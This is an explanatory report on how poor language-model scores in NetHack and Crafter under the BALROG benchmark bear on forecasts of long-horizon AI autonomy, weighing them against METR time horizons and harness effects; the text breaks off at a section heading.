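# What poor NetHack and Crafter scores imply for forecasts of long-horizon AI autonomy

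## The games, the scores and the forecasts they are used for

In November 2024, researchers tested the leading language models on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The models could pass hard exams and answer questions about NetHack's rules and strategy, but the best player among them, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 100, and several scored zero. Twenty-two months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, won the game with control software it had written for itself, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) by Kenny, the blogger who ran the attempt.

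A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. People call it an agent once engineers connect it to tools that let it act, for example by running a command, clicking a button or making a move in a game. Much of the argument about the near future of AI concerns long-horizon autonomy, the ability to finish a long task of many dependent steps without human help. Games are an inexpensive way to test for it. A game of NetHack takes thousands of decisions, each of which depends on earlier ones, and it runs on an ordinary computer. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the 2024 scores, proposes a set of such games to test whether models could take over complex activities that require a long sequence of choices. Anyone who forecasts when agents will do days or weeks of work unaided must decide how much weight to give the game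 scores.

### NetHack and Crafter

NetHack is a roguelike, a turn-based dungeon game with randomly generated levels in which death usually ends the run. The player guides one character down through the dungeon, fighting monsters, solving puzzles and collecting better equipment while searching for the Amulet of Yendor. A win, which players call an ascension, requires carrying the Amulet back out of the dungeon and offering it on the right altar.

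The program builds a new dungeon for every game, so a memorised route is useless. General knowledge carries over, such as which monsters to avoid, which food is safe and when to retreat. The player also has to act on partial information, because the map appears only as the character explores it and the effects of many objects are hidden. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a potion that causes paralysis. A player may learn this by drinking it, and may then realise that the potion can be thrown at an enemy as a weapon.

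Death in NetHack is permanent, a rule known as permadeath. A player whose character starves to death or eats something fatally poisonous on the ten-thousandth move has to start again with nothing. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory in game-playing agents, reports that winning requires descending more than 50 dungeon levels, which often takes tens of thousands of actions. Paglieri and colleagues put the upper end at hundreds of thousands of steps. GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns by the game's own clock.

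People need years to master NetHack, even with online guides. In 2024 the strongest NetHack-playing program was still a set of hand-written rules, and neural networks trained on billions of examples from the game had made very little progress. A language model's low score that year was therefore poor compared with skilled humans, but not unusual for a program that had to learn the game.

Crafter is a much smaller game, a simplified two-dimensional relative of the building game Minecraft. Danijar Hafner released it in 2021 with the paper *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player explores a randomly generated world of grass, forest, water and caves, and has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. The game has 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting wood, while others require a series of earlier steps. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which is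 made from wood, coal and iron near a table and furnace. Mining the iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining the stone requires a wooden one. An episode, or one play of the game, ends when the player dies or, in Hafner's version, after 10,000 steps.

Paglieri and colleagues estimate that a complete game of Crafter takes about a thousand turns and a person can master it in hours, whereas a game of NetHack takes ten thousand to a hundred thousand turns and mastering it takes years. They also list long-term planning among the skills that NetHack tests, but not among those that Crafter tests. Middling Crafter results are therefore weaker evidence about planning than the NetHack results, even though both games require the player to stay alive while pursuing something else.

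### How BALROG tests a model

BALROG, the benchmark that produced most of the scores in this dispute, uses a simple procedure to test language models in six game environments, including NetHack and Crafter.

The software first sends the model the rules of the game and a list of permitted actions, each with a short description. It then describes the situation in words, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and for NetHack adds a map drawn in keyboard characters. The model replies with one action, such as "north" or "eat". The software carries out the action, describes the new situation, and asks for the next one. If the model names an action that does not exist, the software points out the mistake and makes a default move, such as waiting or stepping north. In a second version of the test, the model also receives a picture of the current state of the game, while the record of earlier moves stays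 in text.

Paglieri and colleagues gave every model only the last 16 observations, which is 0.16 percent of the history in a 10,000-move game. The standard test provides no notebook, so a model cannot look up where it left a useful object or which staircase it came down by unless that information appears in those observations. The models also get no worked examples. The researchers considered showing them complete human games first but found it too expensive, because a single NetHack demonstration can fill 700,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text).

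A harness is the software around a model that shows it the situation, carries out its actions and keeps its notes. BALROG's standard harness is deliberately simple so that models can be compared on equal terms. The leaderboard also accepts entries that use a different strategy or a longer window. Outside the leaderboard, researchers have built far more elaborate harnesses, and Fox and colleagues recorded a NetHack score of 40.8 percent with one of them.

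BALROG also runs few episodes. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the leaderboard's results, lists 5 to 25 runs per task, and the 2024 NetHack figures rest on five. That is a small sample for a game in which one bad fight can end a run, as the published uncertainties show. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, averaged 0.37 percent with a standard error of 0.37. Because scores cannot fall below zero, the average and standard error are equal only when exactly one episode scored above zero. GPT-4o therefore scored zero in four games and a little under 2 percent in the fifth.

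### What the NetHack percentage means

NetHack has its own points system, but BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page explains why the researchers set it aside: people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so points are a poor guide to how far a player has come. They built a replacement from records of human games. For each game they noted the deepest dungeon level the player reached, the highest experience level (a measure of the character's strength, which rises as it kills monsters), and whether the game ended in an ascension. They then worked out two fractions:

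- for each dungeon level, the share of human games reaching that level that went on to be won;
- for each experience level, the same share.

A model's score, which this report calls BALROG progression, is the larger of the two fractions at the furthest point the model reached, written as a percentage. The starting position counts as 0 and an ascension as 100. For example, using invented numbers, if 1,000 human games reached a certain dungeon level and 200 of those were won, a model that reaches that level scores at least 20 percent, whatever happens to it next.

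A score of 20 percent means that the model reached a point from which about one human player in five goes on to win. That point may not be a fifth of the way through the dungeon, so the score is not the percentage of the game completed. The best single run in the 2024 tests, by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with images, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its score, calculated from the published average (0.48 percent over five games, only one of which scored above zero), was about 2.4 percent.

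The odds also describe human players, not the model. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually spent a long time making their character strong enough to survive there. A model that hurries down the stairs with a weak character gets the same credit but may die within a few moves, so its score would overstate its prospects, perhaps badly. Progression also counts only the two levels. Good armour, well-chosen resistances and a safe store of food are very important in NetHack, but they add nothing to the score until they help the character go deeper or grow stronger. The measure is still useful because it rises when models play better. It also separates weak players from hopeless ones more finely than a count of wins, which was zero for every language model until 2026. But a progression of 20 percent does not mean that the model would win one game in five.

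### The scores in 2024 and 2026

The headline comparison is 1.57 percent for o1-preview in 2024 against 20.61 percent for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The 2024 score is an average over five episodes, whereas the 2026 score is the best of five, which Fox and colleagues took from the episodes released on the BALROG leaderboard.

| Year | Model | NetHack progression | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.37% | average of five episodes |
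| 2024 | o1-preview | 1.57% | average of five episodes |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with images | about 2.4% | best single episode by any model tested |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.61% | best of five episodes |

Comparing best scores is fairer, and these rose from about 2.4 to 20.61 percent, a factor of between eight and nine. GPT-6 Astra's average must lie between 4.1 percent, the figure if it had scored zero in its other four games, and 20.61 percent. Even the lower figure is more than two and a half times o1-preview's average. The improvement is large by either measure, but the model was still a long way from winning under the standard test in the same year that it won under a different one.

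The 2024 models did better in Crafter. Paglieri and colleagues called the leading models' progress fair and found GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongest across the easier games. The models could collect wood, make tools, find water and fight, but they did not learn to build shelters against the monsters that come at night.

Crafter results need care for another reason, which is that two different scores go by similar names. BALROG counts the share of achievements a model unlocks in an episode and averages this over episodes. Hafner's original score starts with each achievement separately and asks in what percentage of episodes the player unlocked it. It then combines the 22 success rates with a kind of geometric mean. If s₁ to s₂₂ are the success rates in percent, the score is

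S = exp( (1/22) × [ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)] ) − 1.

The logarithms in Hafner's score reward breadth. A player who unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other 11 scores 50 percent on BALROG's measure but only about 9 percent on Hafner's (the square root of 101, minus 1). A player who unlocks each achievement in half of the episodes scores 50 percent on both.

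Human experts score near 50 percent on Hafner's measure, but a model that scores 50 percent on BALROG's Crafter test does not necessarily play as well as they do. BALROG's measure, the plain average of the success rates, is never lower than Hafner's, so the experts would score at least as high on it and probably a good deal higher.

### Time horizons

The forecasts on the other side of the dispute rest mainly on time horizons, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page describes the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It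 then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR warned on 8 May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

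The hours in a time horizon measure how long a skilled person would need for a task, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a skilled person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks have clearer instructions than most paid work and answers that are easier for a computer to check. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely, and says that an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

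METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong by ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons changed much more, and would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another. An error of that size would put a 16-hour horizon anywhere from about 7 to about 37 hours.

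Extending the horizon may also take more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. So a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This counts somewhat in favour of the recent gains, which lie in the range where longer tasks are harder.

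METR's idea of a long task connects games to time horizons. METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A game of NetHack fits METR's description well, because a player must survive the earlier levels to reach the later ones.

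The two measures nevertheless gave very different impressions of the same generation of models. In 2026 METR had to warn that its software tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, while the best episode on the standard NetHack test reached a point from which about four in five human players still lose. Hours of software work cannot be converted into dungeon levels, so the size of the gap cannot be calculated, and people explain it in two ways. Some think poor roguelike scores reveal limits in planning, memory and reliability that will also hold back agents on long tasks outside games, so forecasts based only on time horizons predict long-horizon autonomy too early. Others think the scores mostly reflect how the games present information, how little the test lets a model do, and the lack of training on such games, so targeted effort will remove the gap and the scores should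 barely change a forecast.

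## The case that low scores show limits on sustained autonomy

The argument that poor NetHack scores reveal a general weakness in language models has five steps:

1. Playing NetHack well requires planning with incomplete information, remembering distant events and avoiding fatal mistakes for thousands of moves.
2. Because the levels are random, a model cannot replay a memorised solution.
3. Models know a lot about NetHack, so ignorance does not explain why they play it badly.
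4. Long autonomous work requires the same abilities.
5. A low score in NetHack therefore predicts failure in long autonomous work.

Several groups defend parts of this case. Paglieri and colleagues argue that "the next frontier" for language models "lies in long-horizon reasoning and decision-making", and that the weaknesses they found reflect challenges agents face in the real world. Hugging Face's *TextQuests*, which introduces a test made from 25 classic text adventure games, argues that an open-ended simulated world is a better test of whether an agent can direct its own reasoning over a long and growing record of events than a test of one skill, such as coding. Under the heading "Learning to play games is a proxy for important capabilities", Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compares working out an unfamiliar game with learning a new job. None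 of these publications uses game results to forecast when agents will manage long tasks, though individual commentators have done so.

### What the game demands

Paglieri and colleagues list six abilities that their games test: navigation, exploration, managing resources, working out which earlier action caused a later result, discovering how the game world behaves, and long-term planning. Of their six games, only NetHack and MiniHack, a set of short tasks built on NetHack's engine, require all six abilities.

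Tracing results back to their causes is especially hard in NetHack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an action in one part of the game may have unexpected consequences far away. A character may die on the eighth level because the player left a good weapon behind on the second, and nothing on the screen shows the connection.

The MiniHack results suggest that the models had trouble planning ahead. In one task, Boxoban, the player must push four boulders onto four marked squares. A boulder pushed into a corner is stuck there, so the player has to think several moves ahead. No model solved a single Boxoban puzzle in the 2024 tests, and the best average across all the MiniHack tasks was 15 percent, in the text-only version. These tasks take about a hundred turns. The failures support the argument because they show that the models' trouble is not limited to learning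 NetHack's many rules. But they also complicate it, because if a model cannot plan a hundred moves, its score in a game of ten thousand moves reveals little about its ability to keep working over a long period.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers a mechanism for such failures. The study used clearly structured environments with no randomness, so bad luck could not be the cause. Models that reasoned one step at a time tended to make a short-sighted choice early on. The effects of that choice grew, and the models rarely recovered. With explicit lookahead, which compares where whole sequences of moves lead before choosing the first, the models stayed on a correct path much longer and recovered from mistakes wherever they occurred. Software around the model can therefore substantially reduce this weakness.

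The word "planning" may still misdescribe these failures. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, includes a hand analysis of 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers found poor exploration in 38 runs and memory trouble in 27, with some runs showing both, but an inability to plan in only two. Models could draw up a sensible high-level plan, but they settled too early on a mediocre strategy or failed to retrieve the right information after collecting it. The two studies are compatible if planning includes choosing the next step, which a model can do badly even when it describes a good overall approach.

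Random levels strengthen the case because a model cannot succeed by memorising the map. A model can pass an exam partly because similar questions appeared in its training text, and Pokémon Red has the same map every time, with many walkthroughs online. A Pokémon player who loses a battle also keeps the badges already won and can try again, so a persistent player can finish despite many mistakes. In NetHack, the levels change with each game and death ends it. But random levels only prevent a model from memorising a particular dungeon. A company could still train a model on millions of different dungeons, and a poor score from a model without such training does not show what training would achieve.

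### Knowing the rules and breaking them

The evidence that models know more about NetHack than they use comes mainly from a questionnaire. Paglieri and colleagues put five questions to seven models, each about a mistake that beginners make:

- whether eating rotten food has consequences (it can cause blindness, hallucination or death);
- whether eating too much has consequences (the character can choke to death);
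- what happens when a player climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends at once);
- whether to use a wand of invisibility on a monster (no, because an invisible monster is harder to fight);
- whether to pray to an angry god (no, because the god will punish the player).

For each question, the researchers then graded whether the model's answer matched the NetHack wiki, whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the action, and whether it avoided the action in its own games. They left out the third grade when the situation never came up in play.

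The gap between what the models knew and what they did was clearest with rotten food. The graders marked none of the seven models wrong on whether to avoid it, yet five ate it. The models also choked to death from overeating when their instructions advised against it, which lack of knowledge cannot explain.

The evidence from the stairs is more mixed. Six of the seven models ended their own games by climbing out of the dungeon, but just two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest of Meta's Llama models in the test, identified climbing the stairs as a bad idea when asked. Only these two cases show a failure to use knowledge.

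The table of grades contains 24 cases, across all five questions, in which a model's behaviour could be judged. The model made the mistake in 15. In nine of those it had concluded, at least roughly, that the action was bad, which supports a gap between knowledge and behaviour. In the other six it had not, so some of the failures in 2024 came from ignorance. The gap is clearest for GPT-4o, which ate rotten food and left the dungeon even though the graders marked none of its answers or conclusions wrong.

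Even the clean cases may reflect a weakness in keeping track of the situation rather than in acting on knowledge. A question about rotten food tells the model that the food is rotten. In the game, the model often has to work that out from how long ago a monster died, and the death may already have dropped out of its 16-observation window. A model may know the rule but fail to notice that it applies, a weakness that would still matter at work. Five questions about beginners' mistakes also cover very little of what a good player knows, and someone could answer all five without knowing how to survive the tenth level.

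Other failures in the 2024 games had less to do with knowledge. In NetHack fights, agents often ended up cornered when they should have used a corridor to keep monsters from surrounding them. In a MiniHack task that required crossing a river of lava, they did not use the wand or ring that would have let them cross. In Coin Collector, the agent searches a house of 40 rooms for a coin. The agents returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others completely, and GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. A short memory may explain this, because the shortest route to the coin was 20 steps and a model could see only 16 observations. Misread images cannot, because the game is played entirely in text.

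Newer models with better software showed similar habits. In January 2026, eight months before GPT-6 Astra's win, Kenny built a harness for NetHack and tried different models in it, and they struggled. The models rushed down the stairs before their characters were strong enough to survive below. They ignored food until their characters were hungry, searched for hidden doors in unlikely places, and waited hundreds of turns for monsters that did not exist.

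Rushing downstairs and neglecting food are both failures to prepare for future needs. The imaginary monsters are a different problem. With no enemy attacking and no deadline, the model had plenty of time to check its belief but did not. In September, after the win, Kenny still thought NetHack was a useful test because a model can explain a monster or a piece of equipment well and then fail to apply the explanation.

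Agents also play recklessly in a game with almost no map. In Epoch AI's test on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, they often pursued objectives while taking avoidable damage.

### Whether work needs the same abilities

The argument depends on the claim that work requires the same abilities as NetHack. Suppose an agent has to move a company's billing system to a new database over several weeks. It starts without knowing which other programs rely on the old database, so it has to explore. It must remember why it chose a certain format in the first week, and recognise in the third week that a batch of wrong invoices comes from that choice. It must also stop adding features early enough to leave time for testing. A research project is similar, since the researcher picks experiments without knowing the results and may find out months later that an early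 measurement was faulty. Office work such as organising a conference involves less discovery, but early commitments still limit later choices.

NetHack also has features that most work lacks, and the most important is permadeath. Programmers can catch errors with automatic tests and return to an earlier version of their code, and researchers can repeat an experiment. A NetHack player whose character dies has to start a new game, so the same error rate does far more damage in NetHack than in most offices. Some work is closer to NetHack in this respect, because an agent cannot take back a bank transfer or an email to a customer, and it may not be able to restore a deleted database.

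Most work also involves nothing that attacks the agent, though computer security is an exception. Work rarely depends on reading a map drawn in keyboard characters. A command in the standard test often moves the character a single step, whereas a coding agent can write a short program that changes a thousand files. The coding agent can therefore finish a large piece of work with far fewer decisions, and has fewer chances to go wrong.

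NetHack is in some ways an easier test than workplace tasks. Its goal never changes, its rules are public, and the player never has to ask a manager what the instructions meant or judge whether a report is good enough. A model could win at NetHack and still be poor at work that lacks these simplifications.

Epoch AI's comparison between games and jobs offers less support for using NetHack than it might seem to. Epoch wanted an obscure game, so that models would not know it from training, and one played mostly in text, because many AI systems handle images badly. NetHack is famous, and players have documented it thoroughly online. Its map makes spatial reasoning essential, whereas Earthborne Rangers requires very little. Epoch's claim also concerns whether a system improves as it plays the same game repeatedly. BALROG's scores do not measure this, because its standard test starts the model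 afresh in each game.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer the objection about permadeath by pointing out that an agent can only undo a mistake it notices. A model waiting for an imaginary monster is in no danger, and a saved game would not help it, because it does not know that anything is wrong. An agent could pursue a false assumption in the same way for a week, and long-horizon autonomy means that nobody is there to correct it.

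Some evidence from outside games supports this case. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) examines agents that test computer security by trying to break into systems. In the runs that stalled, the agents already had the information they needed for the next step, but they kept repeating searches and varying their tactics instead of using it. The researchers concluded that a larger memory would not fix this. The agents failed because they chose poorly among the facts they had, not because they were killed or confused by a map drawn in keyboard characters, as can happen in NetHack.

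The reply supports only a narrower claim than the original, that a failing seen in NetHack also occurs in real work. It doesn't show that a model's NetHack score predicts how often the failing will occur there. Permadeath, monsters and single-step commands all lower the score but matter much less in an office. A record of how a model played, such as one showing that it never checked a false belief, is therefore better evidence than its score of how it would do at work.

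### From game scores to timelines

The clearest forecast based on such failures came from Cole Wyeth, an AI theory researcher, in *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread that dates from 2024. In 2025 Wyeth argued that people who expected a dramatic leap in AI within a few years were paying too much attention to models' knowledge and too little to their abilities. Claude had made terrible decisions when running a small vending-machine business, and Gemini had finished Pokémon only with supporting software that its developer adapted during the run. Wyeth also believed that language models were very bad at games like NetHack, but admitted knowing less about those results. Planning in the real world would probably be harder still, because it offers far more possible actions than a game.

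Wyeth's forecast rested on a weakest-link argument. A long task requires many abilities, so an agent's progress depends on the first part at which it fails completely. If models improve quickly at writing code but slowly at acting sensibly over time, the slower ability will eventually limit their progress on long tasks, and the steady growth in time horizons will level off. This is the strongest argument for inferring a later date for autonomy from a bad game score, but it works only if the tasks in question require the ability that the agent lacks in the game.

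Wyeth said that a time horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would prove the argument wrong, and bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before 8 hours. In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from March 2026, warns against taking that number literally, because METR has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them are estimates. Even so, Wyeth conceded the bet and wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not, adding that other evidence had mattered more than this measurement.

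The lost bet is evidence against applying the weakest-link argument to software, where horizons kept growing while models still played NetHack badly. It is weaker evidence about the messier work that METR's tasks leave out. In late 2025 Wyeth still thought that agents were not very useful outside coding, and that games such as Pokémon showed their biggest weakness by far. But Wyeth now explained the weakness differently, and was inclined to bet that it was temporary and came from poor perception or from what AI companies had chosen to train their models to do.

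## The case that low scores come from the games and the test set-up

Wyeth ended by blaming poor perception and companies' choice of training tasks. This fits the rival view that a model may plan well and still score near zero because of the interface and a lack of practice. If these are the causes, engineers can fix them without waiting for models that reason better.

The people who make this case mostly build harnesses or run evaluations. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave models ready-made pieces of code for playing NetHack and concluded that the actions available can "strongly influence" how well they do. Cupiał and Paglieri, who led the work on BALROG, both took part in that study, so some of the argument comes from the benchmark's own creators. Fox and colleagues emphasise which parts of its history an agent can still consult. At the start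 of 2026, Kenny was convinced that a language model would win NetHack only with a meticulous, hand-built harness. None of them blames low scores on the set-up alone, and Cupiał and colleagues say that their agents remain far from solving the game.

### How the set-up could hold back a good planner

NetHack draws its dungeon in keyboard characters, such as @ for the player and dots for floor. A person sees at a glance that a monster is directly above the player. A language model receives the same map as one long string cut into tokens, in which the square directly above comes about 80 characters earlier. One token may also cover several squares of floor, so the model has to count characters within tokens to work out columns. If it miscounts by one, it may miss a doorway or attack an empty square, which will look like bad planning in the record of the game. BALROG partly makes up for this by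 also describing the scene in words, which a model can check the map against.

The standard test also requires one action per reply, usually a single game command such as one step north. Suppose a model decides to search the eastern rooms, pick up some armour and return to the stairs. A person makes that decision once and carries it out, but the model needs dozens of replies. Its record includes its past observations and actions but not its reasons, so it has to guess from its last few moves what it was trying to do and can lose a good plan between replies.

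More replies also mean more chances to make a mistake. If, for illustration, one reply in 500 is a serious blunder, a model would get through 100 replies without one about 82 percent of the time. If it used code to cover the same stretch of play in 10 replies, the figure would be 98 percent.

The record of past moves is incomplete as well as short. Paglieri and colleagues kept the game's messages and the description in words for each past move, but dropped the character's statistics and inventory to keep the text from growing too long. A model can therefore see that it has 9 health points left but not that it had 25 three moves ago, unless it can work that out from the messages.

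Fox and colleagues distinguish the information a model has in front of it when it replies from the information it could look up. BALROG's standard test offers nothing to look up, whereas a coding agent can search a log far longer than the text it can read at once. This matters because nobody knows in advance which details will be needed. An altar on the third level seems useless until the player has to check whether a piece of armour is cursed, and the model cannot plan to use the altar if the harness has deleted the record of it. In Fox and colleagues' tests, adding a complete log raised NetHack scores by up to 2.2 times.

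Lack of practice could also lower scores. AI companies train models by having them attempt tasks, many of them in coding and mathematics, and rewarding the attempts that succeed, but models have mostly just read about NetHack. On this view, the rotten-food mistakes resemble those of someone who has studied the driving manual but never driven. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that memory or reinforcement learning (training by reward) might help models use what they know. Neural networks trained on the game itself have also done poorly, which counts against this explanation. Its defenders can answer that many of those networks began with no general knowledge and met rewards too rarely to learn from them, whereas a language model would start out knowing the rules.

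### The same game for a human player

People who blame the interface can easily overstate how much more it gives a human player than a model. BALROG's list of commands includes "far" moves, which keep the character going in one direction, and a travel command that takes it to a staircase, fountain or altar. Every request includes a map of the part of the level explored so far, which a human player would also see on screen. A model can also attach a note to a level. A model that crosses a long room one square at a time has therefore often ignored a better command. NetHack has no command that explores a whole level, so a harness that adds one gives the model something human players lack.

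Human players have a much longer memory of the game in progress than models do, and they can stop to read about the game. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, an account by staff of the software-testing company Antithesis, call reading the game's source code practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. A model in the standard test cannot consult anything during play, although it has probably seen a good deal of the same material in training.

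Practice is the biggest difference between human players and the models tested. Kenny wrote in the blog *Vaguely Aligned* about playing NetHack on and off for years, and has still never won. People who do win have usually learned from losing many characters, whereas a model taking the standard test starts afresh each time. BALROG progression therefore compares a player on its first game with human records that include those of veterans. A first-time human player would probably not score well either.

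A fair comparison between models and people takes more than giving the model whatever it lacks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of short puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline had no scratch pad and could not run code. When GPT-6 Astra played with both aids, it wrote its own maze solvers and simulators, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

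### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a given test and what it could score with better tools, prompts or training. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap, and how much of it to assume depends on the purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, covers dangerous abilities, so its standard is what a model could do after as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would attempt. For a forecast of useful autonomy, the natural equivalent is the effort a company would put into an agent it meant to rely on. BALROG's standard test is designed to involve far less effort than that.

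The harness can also have a large effect on scores outside games. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on the same questions, which called for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Changing the harness alone moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers cuts it to 14 points. The weakest harness also had different tools, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured harnesses, contrary to Starace's prediction before the tests that better models would depend less on the harness.

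Writers who appeal to the gap may be making any of three claims:

- **Understatement:** the model could score higher than it did.
- **Cheap fixes:** modest changes, of a kind that any serious user would make, would raise the score a lot.
- **Targeted effort:** whatever weakness is left after the cheap fixes would also disappear if a capable team worked on it.

A single better run by the same model is enough to prove that a score understates the model's ability. Almost any score does, so knowing this about a particular score tells a forecaster very little.

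The evidence that easy fixes can raise scores is mixed, because some large gains took specialised work. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, in a simple harness and 62.2 percent in the best public one. But the best harnesses for such tests often build in knowledge of the task, such as separate instructions for finding the fault, writing checks and trying again. An example from ARC Prize gives more support to easy fixes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6 percent, at the same reasoning setting, when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. That is a general feature of OpenAI's service, and the run cost about a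 third less.

The claim about targeted effort matters most for timelines, and neither of those results settles it. Cupiał and colleagues supplied 78 hand-designed skills, which are pieces of code that each carry out many primitive actions on one request. Average progression across 14 models nearly tripled, but only to about 2 percent. From this, a reader could accept that the standard score is too low and that better commands help, and still doubt that engineering could gain the remaining 98 points.

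According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, and its researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models. Some of the contrast between fast-growing horizons and low NetHack scores may therefore come from unequal tuning effort. But anyone who adjusts the game scores upwards to allow for limited tuning should be ready to adjust the horizons upwards too.

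### What to expect if the set-up is to blame

If the low scores come from the games and the test set-up, changes outside the model should raise scores several-fold. The largest gains should go to models that already do well on other long tasks, because a bad interface would be hiding more of their ability. Starace's result for the strongest Anthropic model is weak evidence for this.

NetHack scores should also be a poor guide to other long tasks. A useful test of this is to compare models of similar general strength and see whether the better NetHack players are also the better long-running agents. Comparing older models with newer ones would mislead, because newer models do better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together over the years whether or not they measure the same ability.

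The most discussed prediction is that the gap should close quickly once somebody tries. Kenny's experience seems to support this, since models floundered in January and one won in September, on the third attempt. But the model changed as well as the harness, so GPT-6 Astra may simply have been the first model to overcome real limits on planning. Running January's models in September's harness would help to separate the explanations. If they won or came close, the set-up had been the obstacle. If they hurried downstairs and died as before, the newer model had some ability they lacked.

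Kenny concluded that the carefully handcrafted interface was unnecessary, because GPT-6 Astra built one without Kenny writing or even reading any of the code. The ability to work out what an interface lacks and supply it is directly relevant to autonomy. If earlier models could not do this, part of the apparent fault in the set-up was a weakness in those models.

### Could any result refute it?

Critics can object that this reading excuses every failure. If a model still loses when given a better map, its defenders can blame its memory, and if it loses with a better memory, they can blame its training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop.

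The objection holds against the understatement claim, because no finite series of tests could disprove it. The other two claims can be tested if their defenders say in advance how much work they will allow and what kind. Starace's study shows that this is possible, since one of its registered predictions turned out to be wrong.

The kind of work matters as much as the amount. A fair change shows the model information that a player would have, or carries out something the model has already decided, such as walking to a door it has picked. An instruction not to go below the fourth level until the character is strong enough is different, because a person has done the planning. The library that Cupiał and colleagues built has skills of both kinds. One opens doors, while another, emergency_escape, judging by its name, chooses how to get out of danger, which is a large part of playing NetHack well.

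This gives several results that should count against the reading:

- Scores rise only when people write strategy into the prompt or the code.
- Models with a readable map, a full record and good commands keep dying through the same neglect of food and strength.
- Extensive practice on the game brings early gains and then stalls well short of competent play.

Winning NetHack would not necessarily show that an AI system can plan, either. Ryan and colleagues recount that in 2019 a program called SWAGGINZZZ won the game in record time by predicting its random numbers.

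People who think low scores reflect real limits can make the opposite mistake and credit every success to the harness. Some evaluators avoid the problem by banning help. TextQuests, the Center for AI Safety's test using text-adventure games that can take people more than 30 hours, rules out external tools. Its developers argue in a Hugging Face post that this assesses the model itself more directly. That is reasonable for comparing models, but few companies would put an agent to work without tools. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one with the same minimal harness for every model and one with the features each model's developer provides. The second is usually more relevant to forecasts about agents at work, since an employer would use those features.

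### Awkward interfaces at work

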